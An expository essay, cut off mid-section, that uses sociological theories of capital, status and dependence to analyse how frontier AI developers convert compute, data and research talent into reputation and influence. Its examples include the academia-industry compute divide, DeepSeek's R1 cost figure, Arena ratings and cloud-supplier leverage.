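# How compute, data and talent become status and influence among frontier AI developers

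## What does it mean for a resource to turn into status or influence?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for customers, for the regard of researchers, investors and governments, and for a say in how people build, test and regulate AI. Sociologists studied similar contests among scientists, banks and families long before the AI industry existed. Their concepts help explain how a developer gains a reputation, or the ability to set rules that others follow, from its chips, data or researchers.

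In late 2026 the American frontier developers are Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Z.ai, train models that come close to theirs. Many of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can run and change them. No official body decides which companies count as frontier developers. The label depends partly on reputation, so the companies contest who belongs on the list.

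All frontier AI developers need compute, the processing capacity (chips, data centres and electric power) used to train and run models. They also need data, some of which is proprietary, meaning text, code, recordings or usage records that one company holds and its rivals cannot freely obtain. And they need research talent, the skill to design models, plan and repair long training runs, and judge which ideas are worth trying.

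### Fields, capital and conversion

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1986), in *The Forms of Capital*, objected to economists who count only money and what sells for money as capital, and added cultural and social capital to economic capital. Cultural capital consists of knowledge and skill, the qualifications that certify them, and objects such as books, instruments and machines that contain their makers' knowledge. Social capital is what a person can draw on through lasting relationships. In this wide sense, capital is any resource that gives its holder an advantage in a given field, an arena whose members compete for the same stakes and take account of one another. A doctorate in mathematics, for example, helps its holder much more in a university than in a fish market. According to the publisher's description of Bourdieu's lectures on the subject, forms of capital exist only in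 relation to fields, although economic and cultural capital count for something in all of them.

Conversion is the use of one kind of capital to gain another, and Bourdieu stressed that it takes work. Money buys some goods at once, but it can secure a friend's help in an emergency only if somebody has kept up the friendship for years, apparently for its own sake. A family that wants educated children must support them through years in which they earn nothing. Bourdieu therefore measured conversion in labour-time, counting both the time spent accumulating the capital and the time needed to convert it. Some of the value can be lost in the process. The friend may prove ungrateful, and a degree may be worth less than the student expected because too many others now hold one. This last case is a change in the conversion rate, the amount of one kind of capital that a given amount of another brings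 in a field at a given time. Similarly, a developer that buys chips in the hope of prestige may gain less than it expected if every rival buys as many.

Bourdieu's remarks on machines apply almost directly to AI. He observed that a person needs only economic capital to own a machine, but using it for its purpose also takes skill, either the owner's or that of people who work for him. People take years to acquire such skill and cannot transfer it as they would property. Bourdieu saw that this creates a problem for patrons and employers, who want a person's competence without appearing to have bought the person, because much of the authority an expert lends them comes from seeming independent. He also expected skilled employees to grow stronger as more knowledge goes into machines, unless the owners manage to set them in competition with one another.

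Bourdieu argues that a resource counts for more once people see it as merit. The money and time behind a skill are usually out of sight, so others take the skill for a personal quality. Cultural capital can then work as symbolic capital, "unrecognized as capital and recognized as legitimate competence". People defer to a recognised authority without payment, whereas someone who is merely rich has to pay for cooperation each time. His example of how institutions create such recognition is the competitive examination, which turns a tiny difference in marks between the last candidate admitted and the first one refused into a lasting difference of rank. Rankings of AI models can have a similar effect. If a company comes first because it spent the most, and readers take the result as proof of better science, the company has turned money into symbolic capital.

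Bourdieu also described how resources become influence. He argued that the unequal distribution of capital gives some members of a field the power to impose the rules that most favour the capital they already hold.

This theory should be applied to companies with caution. Bourdieu first used the idea of cultural capital to explain why children from different social classes do unequally well at school, and much of his argument concerns how families pass it on slowly and half-hidden from view, a process with no close counterpart in companies. He also held that a gain in one area always involves a loss in another, so nothing in these exchanges is simply wasted. Taken strictly, that makes the theory hard to refute, because any failed investment can be reinterpreted afterward as a conversion that involved a large loss. The concept is useful only where it lets someone identify in advance which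 conversions should fail.

Bourdieu also wrote more about rivalry than about cooperation. The sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam gave alliances a larger part in their 2012 book *A Theory of Fields*. They distinguish incumbents, who benefit from a field's current rules, from challengers, who would benefit from different ones. Challengers mostly go along with the existing order while they wait for an opening, which often comes from a shock in a neighbouring field or from the state. To use it they need allies, and so they need what Fligstein and McAdam call social skill, the ability to persuade others that a common project serves them too. Among AI developers, a company that cannot afford the largest training runs might gain if its peers came to admire openness or low cost as much as capability. It would have reason to seek allies among universities, smaller firms and governments that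 want the same change.

### Status, influence and power

Status is the rank that others in a field give an actor. Influence is the ability to change what others do or which rules they accept. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance. A supplier that can hold back chips has power over a developer that depends on them, whether or not anyone in the field admires the supplier.

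*Markets, Hierarchies, and Status Orders* (Podolny, 1993) retells a case from Peter Blau (1955) that separates formal power, status and influence. Sixteen auditors in a small federal bureau checked whether firms complied with two laws. Their supervisor forbade them to consult one another and told them to bring every difficulty to him. They talked anyway, about five times an hour on average, and many of the conversations were about work. Status within the group decided whose advice counted. High-status auditors could propose something new and expect a hearing, while those of lower status kept their ideas to themselves because they expected the others to ignore or ridicule them. The supervisor had formal power over the office, but its most respected auditors had influence that he had not given them and had tried to prevent.

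Status also depends on who does the ranking. The summary of Podolny (2008), in *Status Signals*, gives the example of Wal-Mart, which rich Americans rank low as a place to shop but high as a place to invest. A developer's rank among investors may likewise differ from its rank among academic researchers, and a resource that raises one need not raise the other.

### How rank lowers costs

In *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition*, Podolny (1992) defined a producer's status as the degree to which people in the market perceive its product as better than its competitors' products. He assumed that status is only loosely tied to actual quality, which is a reason to study it separately. The tie is loose partly because news of a change in quality takes time to spread, and chance affects whom it reaches. People also judge a firm by its partners, so a tie to a prestigious partner raises its status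 and a tie to an obscure one lowers it. They rely on other signals too, such as prices and clients, which are themselves unreliable.

Podolny's test case was investment banking in the United States, where banks buy newly issued bonds from companies and sell them to investors. A lead bank usually gathers a syndicate of at least ten or twenty others to share the work. Each bank has to judge whether the issuer is sound and whether investors will want the bonds, and checking costs money. The head of a middle-sized bank told Podolny that when Goldman Sachs or Salomon Brothers called with an offer, half the time his firm hardly checked, and "you just say yes". When a smaller firm called, his bank looked harder and was less likely to join. A famous bank therefore assembles its syndicate more cheaply, even if the bond is no better.

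*Why the Best Firms Charge Less* (Cantillan 2026) recounts the statistical part of Podolny's study, which covered 2,782 issues of investment-grade corporate bonds from 1982 to 1987. Podolny measured status from the advertisements that announced each issue in the financial press, which list the participating banks in brackets of descending prestige. Banks cared enough about these brackets that in 1987 ten of them withdrew from a $2.4 billion offering because the advertisement placed thirteen regional and minority-owned firms ahead of them. He then compared status with the spread, the margin the bank keeps, controlling for the size of the issue, its credit rating and the bank's history with the client, among other things. Each additional unit of status was associated with a spread 0.080 percentage points, or eight basis points, lower. First Boston, in second place, was roughly one unit above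 Kidder Peabody, in fourteenth, which allowed it to underbid Kidder Peabody by about eight basis points. Bankers in this market joked that a client's loyalty was worth one basis point.

The most admired banks charged the least, as Podolny had predicted for this market. Clients there will not pay extra for a name, so a bank with lower costs can use its advantage only by offering a price that others cannot match. But Podolny observed prices and inferred costs. A large sales force, rather than rank, could also explain why a bank placed bonds cheaply. The finding therefore makes it likely that status lowers a bank's costs, but it does not measure that effect directly.

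The advantage has built-in limits. A bank whose partners trust its name instead of checking cannot take on every doubtful issuer, because the partners would soon start checking again. Rank can also be expensive to acquire. *The Cost of Status* uses a decade of data on competitive bidding to examine why firms may accept lower profits to gain or keep their standing. It treats such contests as partly social ceremonies, in which a firm can gain rank from a bid that loses money.

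Podolny's reasoning suggests that an AI developer's status should matter most where its quality is hard to judge, because people use status as a substitute for knowing quality. Status should matter less to a software company, which can try two models on its own work in an afternoon, than to a young researcher choosing an employer, who cannot test what three years there will do for her career. A government that wants advice on the risks of future systems has even less information to judge by.

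### Cumulative advantage

Once rank brings material benefits, those benefits can produce more rank. This process, in which those who are ahead gain more because they are ahead, is called cumulative advantage. The sociologist Robert Merton described one version of it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates reported that famous scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little, both when they publish together and when they make the same discovery independently. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. He also described a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached a committee of the British Association with his name missing. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found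 merit in it after learning that Rayleigh had written it.

Merton pointed out that institutions give honoured scientists better facilities, which they can use to do work that brings further recognition. The same holds for organisations. His 1988 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* gives figures for American universities. Ten of them received about 28 per cent of the $4.4 billion the federal government spent on academic research in 1981. Two thirds of the 500 students who won National Science Foundation fellowships in 1983 chose one of fifteen universities. Of the American laureates who did their prize-winning research at a university, 49 per cent did it at one of five, which employed less than 3 per cent of all academic staff.

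Such concentration would also arise if the best universities simply deserved their resources, so the figures alone do not establish the effect. Comparisons of similar papers provide stronger evidence. Stephen Cole, whose study Merton cites, found that physicists cited papers of roughly equal quality sooner when the author already had a reputation. (He judged quality by citations in later years, which reputation may also have raised.) The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two consecutive papers from a joint project. The paper with the better-known Lewontin as senior author received about 525 citations, and the other about 310. They attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, although one paper described a method and the other its application, so the two were not quite equivalent. Evidence on whether gaps keep widening is mixed. One study of chemists and biochemists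 found that inequality in publication counts grew as a cohort aged, but inequality in citation rates did not.

Merton also did not expect the process to run forever. He speculated that talented young people would leave departments crowded with talented elders, that less wealthy universities would concentrate their money on a few subjects, and that governments would spread funds more widely.

### The credibility cycle

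Merton treated recognition as the basic reward of science. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar treated it as working capital as well. Latour spent about two years in the 1970s observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and *Laboratory Life* (1979) describes what he and Woolgar called a cycle of credibility. A grant provides money for equipment, which scientists use to produce data. From the data they build arguments, which they publish in articles. Colleagues who find the articles useful grant recognition, which makes the scientists' next application believable, and a new grant starts the cycle again. Latour and Woolgar did not regard any one stage as the real goal. They compared scientists to small companies that judge their success by how much their operations grow and how fast their capital circulates.

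Neither of them wrote about AI companies, and the following version for a frontier developer is an adaptation. Each conversion in it can fail.

1. Money buys or rents compute. The conversion fails if chips are sold out, if a site has no power connection, or if a supplier prefers another customer.
2. Compute, with data and skilled staff, yields a model. A training run can go wrong, or it can end in a model no better than one that a rival already offers. This is Bourdieu's gap between owning a machine and being able to use it.
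3. The model yields a recognised result. Here the decision passes to outsiders. They may distrust the test, suspect that the model saw the answers during training, or have no access to the model and so no means of checking the company's own account.
4. The result attracts recruits and customers. Researchers may credit the individuals who did the work and try to hire them away. Customers may admire the result and buy a cheaper model that is good enough.
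5. Recruits and customers bring money, from sales or from investors who expect sales. Sales may not cover the cost of the next round, which tends to be larger than the last.

The adapted cycle differs most from the original at the third step. Merton said that a scientist establishes ownership of a discovery by giving it away. Colleagues can use the work, and in return they owe the scientist an acknowledgement. A developer can instead win recognition for what a model does while keeping the method secret. Its peers then learn that something is possible but not how to do it, and they have less to check. Investors can also fund a company based on results they expect, so it may repeat the cycle several times while the last step is still only promised.

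### How the three resources differ

The conversions are not equally open to compute, data and talent, because a rival can acquire some of these far more easily than others.

| | Can a developer buy it? | Can a rival copy it? | Can outsiders see it? | Can it walk out of the door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, or rent it, as far as supply allows | Not the hardware itself, but a rival with money can buy the same kind | Partly: buildings and power lines are visible, their use is not | No, though a lease can end |
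| Proprietary data | Partly: owners license some of it, while records of a company's own users come only with users | Yes, cheaply, once somebody has access | Hardly; outsiders rely on what the company discloses | Yes, as a file or in a partner's hands, though contracts and law may forbid it |
| Research talent | A company can hire the person's work, not own the skill | Slowly, by training or experience | Partly, through publications and reputation | Yes, and often with know-how that nobody wrote down |

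Compute is the easiest of the three to buy, so it should do the least to distinguish companies of similar wealth. It is also the only one a company can't lose through a resignation or a leak. A researcher, by contrast, brings a reputation that outsiders can already see, which makes her unusually useful for gaining status, but she keeps that reputation when she leaves. Data gives a company an advantage mostly by improving its model, because few outsiders can judge the data itself.

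### Structure and local decisions

The explanations so far rest on positions and resources. Many scholars in science and technology studies, the discipline that examines how people make scientific facts and technical objects, distrust such explanations. They argue that technologies are shaped by accidents, negotiations and materials that don't behave as expected. On this view, a researcher who starts from who holds how much capital will miss the encounters in which people settled the outcome. Actor-network theory, which Latour helped to found, takes this approach furthest. It traces the connections among people, animals and objects, including software, without assuming any larger structure.

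Shestakofsky and Petre (2024), in *Structures of Capital and Sociotechnical Change*, accept that this approach corrects the older habit of treating technical change as inevitable. But they argue that it gives too little attention to the conditions in which the encounters happen, especially who finances them. They support this with fieldwork at two startups that depended on venture capital, which investors provide in exchange for a share in young firms, knowing that most will fail and hoping that a few will bring enormous returns.

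Shestakofsky observed a company he calls AllDone, whose website matched customers with local services such as house cleaning and guitar lessons. The product manager told staff that the team would choose projects partly based on what the next round of investors would want to see. An engineer later proposed giving sellers more control over their profiles, so that satisfied sellers would recommend the site. The director of engineering rejected the idea, and the team never developed it. He said the company was losing a lot of money and needed a story that would appeal to investors, and that growth on the scale they wanted came from search engines rather than referrals.

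Petre spent six months at Chartbeat, an older startup that sold live audience figures to newsrooms. Some clients wanted advice on how to use the figures. An employee explained that the company's funding made this hard to offer, because investors value a software firm at a multiple of its income and a consulting firm at little more than the hours it bills. Journalists mostly had to interpret the numbers themselves, and Shestakofsky and Petre report that this led to confusion and power struggles in newsrooms. Meanwhile, Chartbeat put considerable effort into features that would keep clients from cancelling, such as a dial that looked broken when a site's traffic was exceptionally high.

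These cases answer the objection better than a purely structural argument could, because they show the structure operating in an ordinary conversation. No investor was in the room at AllDone, but a manager's guess about what investors would like was enough. Two cases cannot show what either company would have done with other funding, and the director's point about search traffic might have ended the proposal even in a firm without investors. Both companies were also small, and neither trained frontier models. But if Shestakofsky and Petre are right, Google and Meta, which can pay for AI research largely out of advertising revenue, should abandon different projects from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have relied heavily on outside investors.

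## How much standing does compute buy?

Compute only partly determines an AI developer's standing. Companies with enormous amounts of compute rank far above universities, but among those companies, the ones with the most compute do not clearly rank highest. If compute reliably brought standing, developers' rank would mostly follow their wealth, because compute is easier to buy than data or talent.

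### From chips to reputation

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until the model predicts its training data better. More compute allows a larger model, more data or both. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that language models' prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used in training. By this formula, ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and twice as much lowers it by about 3 per cent. These percentages don't measure usefulness, since a small drop in error can make a large difference to what a model can do. But they suggest that a developer gains little from having slightly more compute than a rival, while one with a hundredth of its rival's compute is at a serious disadvantage unless it has much better methods.

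Researchers also need compute to test ideas on a small scale before committing to an expensive training run. A team with more chips can test more ideas and tolerate more failures. Once the company starts selling the model, it needs still more chips to answer customers' requests.

A better model may then reach the top of a public ranking, which attracts customers and recruits and continues the credibility cycle. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that this process creates a cumulative advantage, but it is a narrative review and does not test the claim.

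Outsiders can observe how much compute a developer has and where it ranks much better than what happens in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of data centres from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies construct them. For xAI's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee, Epoch AI (2026) worked out the likely final capacity partly from the number of coolers beside the buildings. Rankings are public, but developers keep most of the work in between secret, including how much compute went into a particular model and how many experiments failed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

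Epoch AI therefore estimates the training compute of many models indirectly. One method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Another counts arithmetic operations, which for a standard language model come to about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Where neither method works, Epoch AI can infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute produces good models, because the method depends on that already being true.

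### How companies left universities behind

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a margin that surprised the organisers. Its makers had trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that most people then used for video games. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated the surprise as a natural experiment, collecting 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, where researchers soon adopted the new approach, and the other 47 covered subjects it affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

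Ahmed and Wahed estimated how many papers each group of organisations would have published at the AI conferences without AlexNet. They used generalised synthetic control, which finds the mix of trends at the other conferences that best matches an AI conference before 2012 and projects it forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected number of papers.

The 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than projected. The 50 top-ranked universities published about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about 6 fewer, a loss of roughly a quarter. Ahmed and Wahed found no clear effect when they repeated the test on software engineering conferences or with a false starting date of 2009, which makes it less likely that the method created the result.

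Ahmed and Wahed have stronger evidence that the groups diverged than that compute was the cause. AI researchers also came to need larger datasets and rarer skills after 2012. To isolate compute, Ahmed and Wahed used OpenAI's yearly estimates of the computing power behind the largest models, but this is one number a year for the entire field, so anything else that grew over the same years could produce a similar pattern.

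Compute alone also makes it hard to explain the success of the top universities, which had far less of it than the technology companies. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the companies had chips and data, while these universities had people who knew how to use them. Joint papers fit this explanation. Companies published about 41 more papers a year per conference with universities, but only 8 more on their own. Their joint work grew about six times as much with the top 50 universities as with those ranked 301 to 500. Less prominent universities thus missed out on both the equipment and the prestigious partners.

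Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, extended the comparison in a 2023 article in *Science*. They summarised the main figures for Brookings, a policy institute, in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Industry models tested on ImageNet in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than university models. Industry hired 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with university partners, had the leading model 26 per cent of the time in 2013 and 90 per cent in 2022.

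These figures combine compute, people and results, so we cannot separate each input's contribution. Eastwood's *Study*, written for MIT's business school, reports that the researchers measured size by the number of parameters, so size is also an imperfect stand-in for compute. Thompson told Eastwood that universities find it hard to specialise in a cheaper part of the work, because anyone who wants to add a new ability to a large language model has to build on the whole model. Thompson contrasted this with drug development, where academics can identify promising targets at a reasonable cost and leave the expensive trials to companies.

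Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, ranked 650 notable models by compute relative to other models of their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65 per cent of the models in the top quarter in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. They also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with at least one industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did, and around 30 per cent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best academic team.

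Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics withdrew from subjects as those subjects became more compute-intensive. Across 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in compute-related words in abstracts went with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. Academics may still have preferred other questions, and Besiroglu and colleagues accept that academic research is more varied and often needs less compute. Many academics turned to models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT, a language model from Google, and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Google therefore gained some influence over what university researchers worked on, in addition to producing its own results.

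### Do researchers feel short of compute?

Compute does not appear to be the main constraint on most AI research. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, which received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

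Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between academics and industry researchers in the number of GPU-hours used for their most compute-intensive project. This could still be consistent with the fivefold gap in hardware, because an hour on an old, slow chip counts as much as an hour on the newest one. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use cheaper GPUs.

Their sample explains most of the remaining conflict. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, and probably few of the others were training the largest models. Researchers also tend to choose projects they can carry out. One respondent wrote that they deliberately picked projects that compute did not block, and that there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough, and were more likely to call it an important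 factor in leaving academia. So a researcher can have a good career without much compute, though probably not one spent training frontier models. Gelles and colleagues write that compute limits progress on large general-purpose models, a problem that affects a small minority of the people they surveyed.

The gap has widened further for that minority. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to industry, 5 to collaborations between industry and universities, 2 to other organisations and 1 to academia alone. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, based on criteria such as record performance, historical importance and citations. The count therefore partly measures recognition, and universities working alone have nearly disappeared from it.

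### Does the developer with the most compute come first?

Comparing universities with companies shows little about what happens when every competitor has hundreds of thousands of chips. The size of data centres is one test. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the power their computing equipment could draw in November 2026. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, came first with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824. San Diego's average electricity demand is about 800 megawatts. The order can change with the measure because more efficient chips do more work per megawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

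On either measure, xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, has one of the two largest sites in the world. Its Grok models are not obviously among the two best regarded, though they did well on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The table shows Arena ratings from March 2026, which HumanXAI (2026) reports from Stanford HAI's index, beside Stanford HAI's count of notable models and Epoch AI's estimates of compute. It gives compute in H100 equivalents, which express different chips in terms of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

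| Developer | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Arena rating, March 2026 | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million at the end of 2025, well below OpenAI | 1,503 | 7 |
| xAI | 200,000 at one site in February 2025, more later | 1,495 | 5 |
| Google | About 5 million in the whole company; its AI laboratory's share is unclear | 1,494 | 12 |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million at the end of 2025 | 1,481 | 19 |
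| Alibaba | No comparable estimate | 1,449 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | Disputed | 1,424 | 4 |

Rating differences matter less than the order suggests. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters prefer a model with a lead of d points in a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI corresponds to 51 per cent, and its 22-point lead over OpenAI to 53 per cent. Voters would choose Anthropic's model even over DeepSeek's, which is 79 points behind, only about 61 per cent of the time. Arena voters may also reward a pleasant style over a correct answer.

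So xAI is a doubtful example of a developer with much compute and low rank. It was almost level with the leader in votes, but OpenAI had nearly four times as many notable models. The dates also make the comparison harder, because measuring a data centre in November 2026 does little to explain how people judged a model in March. A site's owner may also share it with other developers, as SpaceX agreed to do when it let Anthropic use Colossus 2 from June 2026.

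Anthropic and OpenAI make a better comparison because there are estimates of the compute each used shortly before the March ranking. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* derives OpenAI's figure from the electric power the company disclosed, and gives a less certain figure for Anthropic. Anthropic had significantly less compute but a slightly higher rating, which suggests that rank doesn't simply follow total compute. But the totals include the chips that serve customers, so OpenAI may not have used more compute for the models that voters compared.

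Owning the hardware brings even less standing as a model developer. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but only Google is among the six developers in the table. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that Google owns roughly a quarter of the world total, but notes that much of this serves other companies or other parts of Google. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

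### DeepSeek and the price of a reputation

DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed by a hedge fund, released an open-weight model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's best models then did. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek a month earlier, but within days its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips. R1 briefly matched the best American models in February, according to Quartz.

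Much of this reaction came from a figure of about $5.6 million, which many commentators took for the cost of the model. DeepSeek had published the figure in its December 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it later built R1. It calculated the figure from 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

That number of hours is believable for the training run itself. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the run would have taken about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the stated time, the chips would have had to run at about a third of their rated 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large run. Anyone can check the parameter count in the published model, but the token count is DeepSeek's own claim.

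The dispute is mainly about what the figure leaves out. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments, which include the attempts from which its staff learned to train V3 cheaply. In early 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated, without audited accounts, that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation and had spent more than a billion dollars on servers. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, in which case some of the compute behind R1 was OpenAI's. A low figure made DeepSeek look brilliant, while a high one helped American developers justify their spending.

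If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek had less compute than xAI, whose first Colossus site reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But DeepSeek had far more than a typical university department. Its rise therefore suggests that a developer can match richer rivals with a fraction of their compute, though it is weak evidence that very little compute would be enough.

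DeepSeek's reputation also grew because people believed it had used so few chips. If Google had released an equally good model that month, investors would hardly have panicked. Observers judged the result against the resources they thought it had required, and took the difference as a sign of skill. In Bourdieu's terms, R1 brought more symbolic capital because it seemed to have required little economic capital. When a developer is known for its huge data centres, people can attribute its successes to money rather than skill.

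### Entry condition or ranking factor?

Compute could be an entry condition for standing, which would exclude developers that have too little but not help those that already have enough. Or it could be a ranking factor, in which case every substantial addition would move a developer up.

There is strong evidence that developers need large amounts of compute to reach the frontier. Universities have many able researchers and a long tradition of publishing, yet they have almost vanished from the list of notable models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that even ProtT5-XXL, the largest model of its type from an academically led team, used less than 1 per cent of the compute behind the largest industry model, although the team had access to a national laboratory's supercomputers. No developer has reached the frontier with a university's resources. Developers need access to compute but do not have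 to own it, as Anthropic and OpenAI reached the top without owning much hardware.

Whether compute also affects how frontier developers rank against one another is much less certain. Kaplan's formula suggests some effect, but a small one between companies whose compute differs by a factor of two. Differences in skill, data or the purpose of a model could easily hide it. The effect is also harder to find when comparing only companies that have already reached the frontier, just as height seems to matter less in basketball when looking only at professional players. Reputation can also increase compute, because investors and cloud companies are more willing to supply a developer that is already highly regarded.

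There are too few cases to separate these possibilities. Epoch AI estimates the compute of five leading American developers. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so by the usual statistical standard only a perfect match between the rankings by compute and by standing, or a perfect reversal, would be distinguishable from chance. An imperfect match would be consistent with a moderate effect of compute or with none. It would be more informative to study a developer whose compute changed suddenly while its staff and methods stayed much the same, provided outsiders could tell how much of the new compute it spent on training.

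The compute needed to compete also keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Stanford HAI gives the same yearly rate for the world's total AI compute since 2022. At that rate, a developer that matched the largest site and then stopped expanding would have half the largest site's capacity after seven months and less than a tenth after two years. Better methods might delay the consequences, as they did for DeepSeek. But a developer cannot buy compute once and then rely on its reputation. It may have to keep buying or renting chips to stay in the competition, even if they don't raise its rank.

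## Who has the upper hand when a developer rents its compute?

The companies that rent compute to Anthropic and OpenAI can raise prices, serve another customer first, or ask for a share of the business in return for chips. Their leverage depends on what they would lose if the developer left.

### Power and dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends more on A the more it wants something A controls, and less the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere. On this view nobody is powerful in general. Microsoft may have a lot of power over a startup that rents its servers and very little over a government that regulates it. Each side usually needs something from the other, so an observer has to estimate how much each depends on the other before deciding who has the upper hand.

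The table gives an example with invented numbers. Delta, a developer, rents chips from Northcloud, a cloud company, then adds a second supplier, either by moving business away from Northcloud or by growing. The last two rows show what Delta and Northcloud would each still be missing six months after they break with each other. In this example, Delta could at first replace a fifth of Northcloud's chips in that time, and two fifths once it has a second supplier that can expand. Northcloud could find new tenants for four fifths of the chips Delta gives up.

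| Invented figures | One main supplier | Delta moves business to a second supplier | Delta doubles its spending and adds a second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta's yearly spending on compute | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Amount paid to Northcloud | $9 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Northcloud's share of Delta's compute | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Northcloud's total revenue | $60 billion | $56 billion | $61 billion |
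| Delta's share of Northcloud's revenue | 15% | 9% | 16% |
| Compute Delta would still lack after a break | 72% | 30% | 30% |
| Revenue Northcloud would still lack after a break | 3% | 2% | 3% |

If Delta relies on Northcloud as its main supplier, ending the relationship would hurt Delta far more than Northcloud. Adding a second supplier reduces Northcloud's share of Delta's compute and makes that share easier to replace. But if Delta moves existing business to the second supplier, it becomes a less important customer to Northcloud, which then has less reason to keep it happy. A growing developer avoids this problem because it can add a supplier without buying less from the first.

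If chips became plentiful, power would shift toward Delta even under the same contract. If Northcloud could then re-let only a fifth of Delta's capacity, a break with the larger Delta would cost Northcloud 13 per cent of its revenue instead of 3, and Delta would replace the lost chips sooner.

### Ways to depend less

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They warned against judging dependence only by how much money changes hands, since an office, for example, spends little on electricity but can't work without it.

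They also described what an organisation can do when it depends too heavily on another. It can diversify by finding other suppliers or customers. It can ally itself with the supplier through a long contract or a joint venture, so that both sides know what to expect. It can absorb the supplier by buying it. Or it can co-opt the supplier, for instance with a board seat or a stake in the profits, so that the supplier loses money if it treats the organisation badly. But a co-opted supplier learns more about the organisation and may want a say in its decisions.

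A company can end its dependence on another most completely by merging with it, but a weak company can rarely do this. In a 2005 study of mergers among American public companies, Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while a large imbalance of power made them less likely. They argue that the stronger side has little reason to give up its advantage.

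### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider. Microsoft's revenue that year was about $126 billion, and almost none of it came from OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore much more dependent on Microsoft than the reverse.

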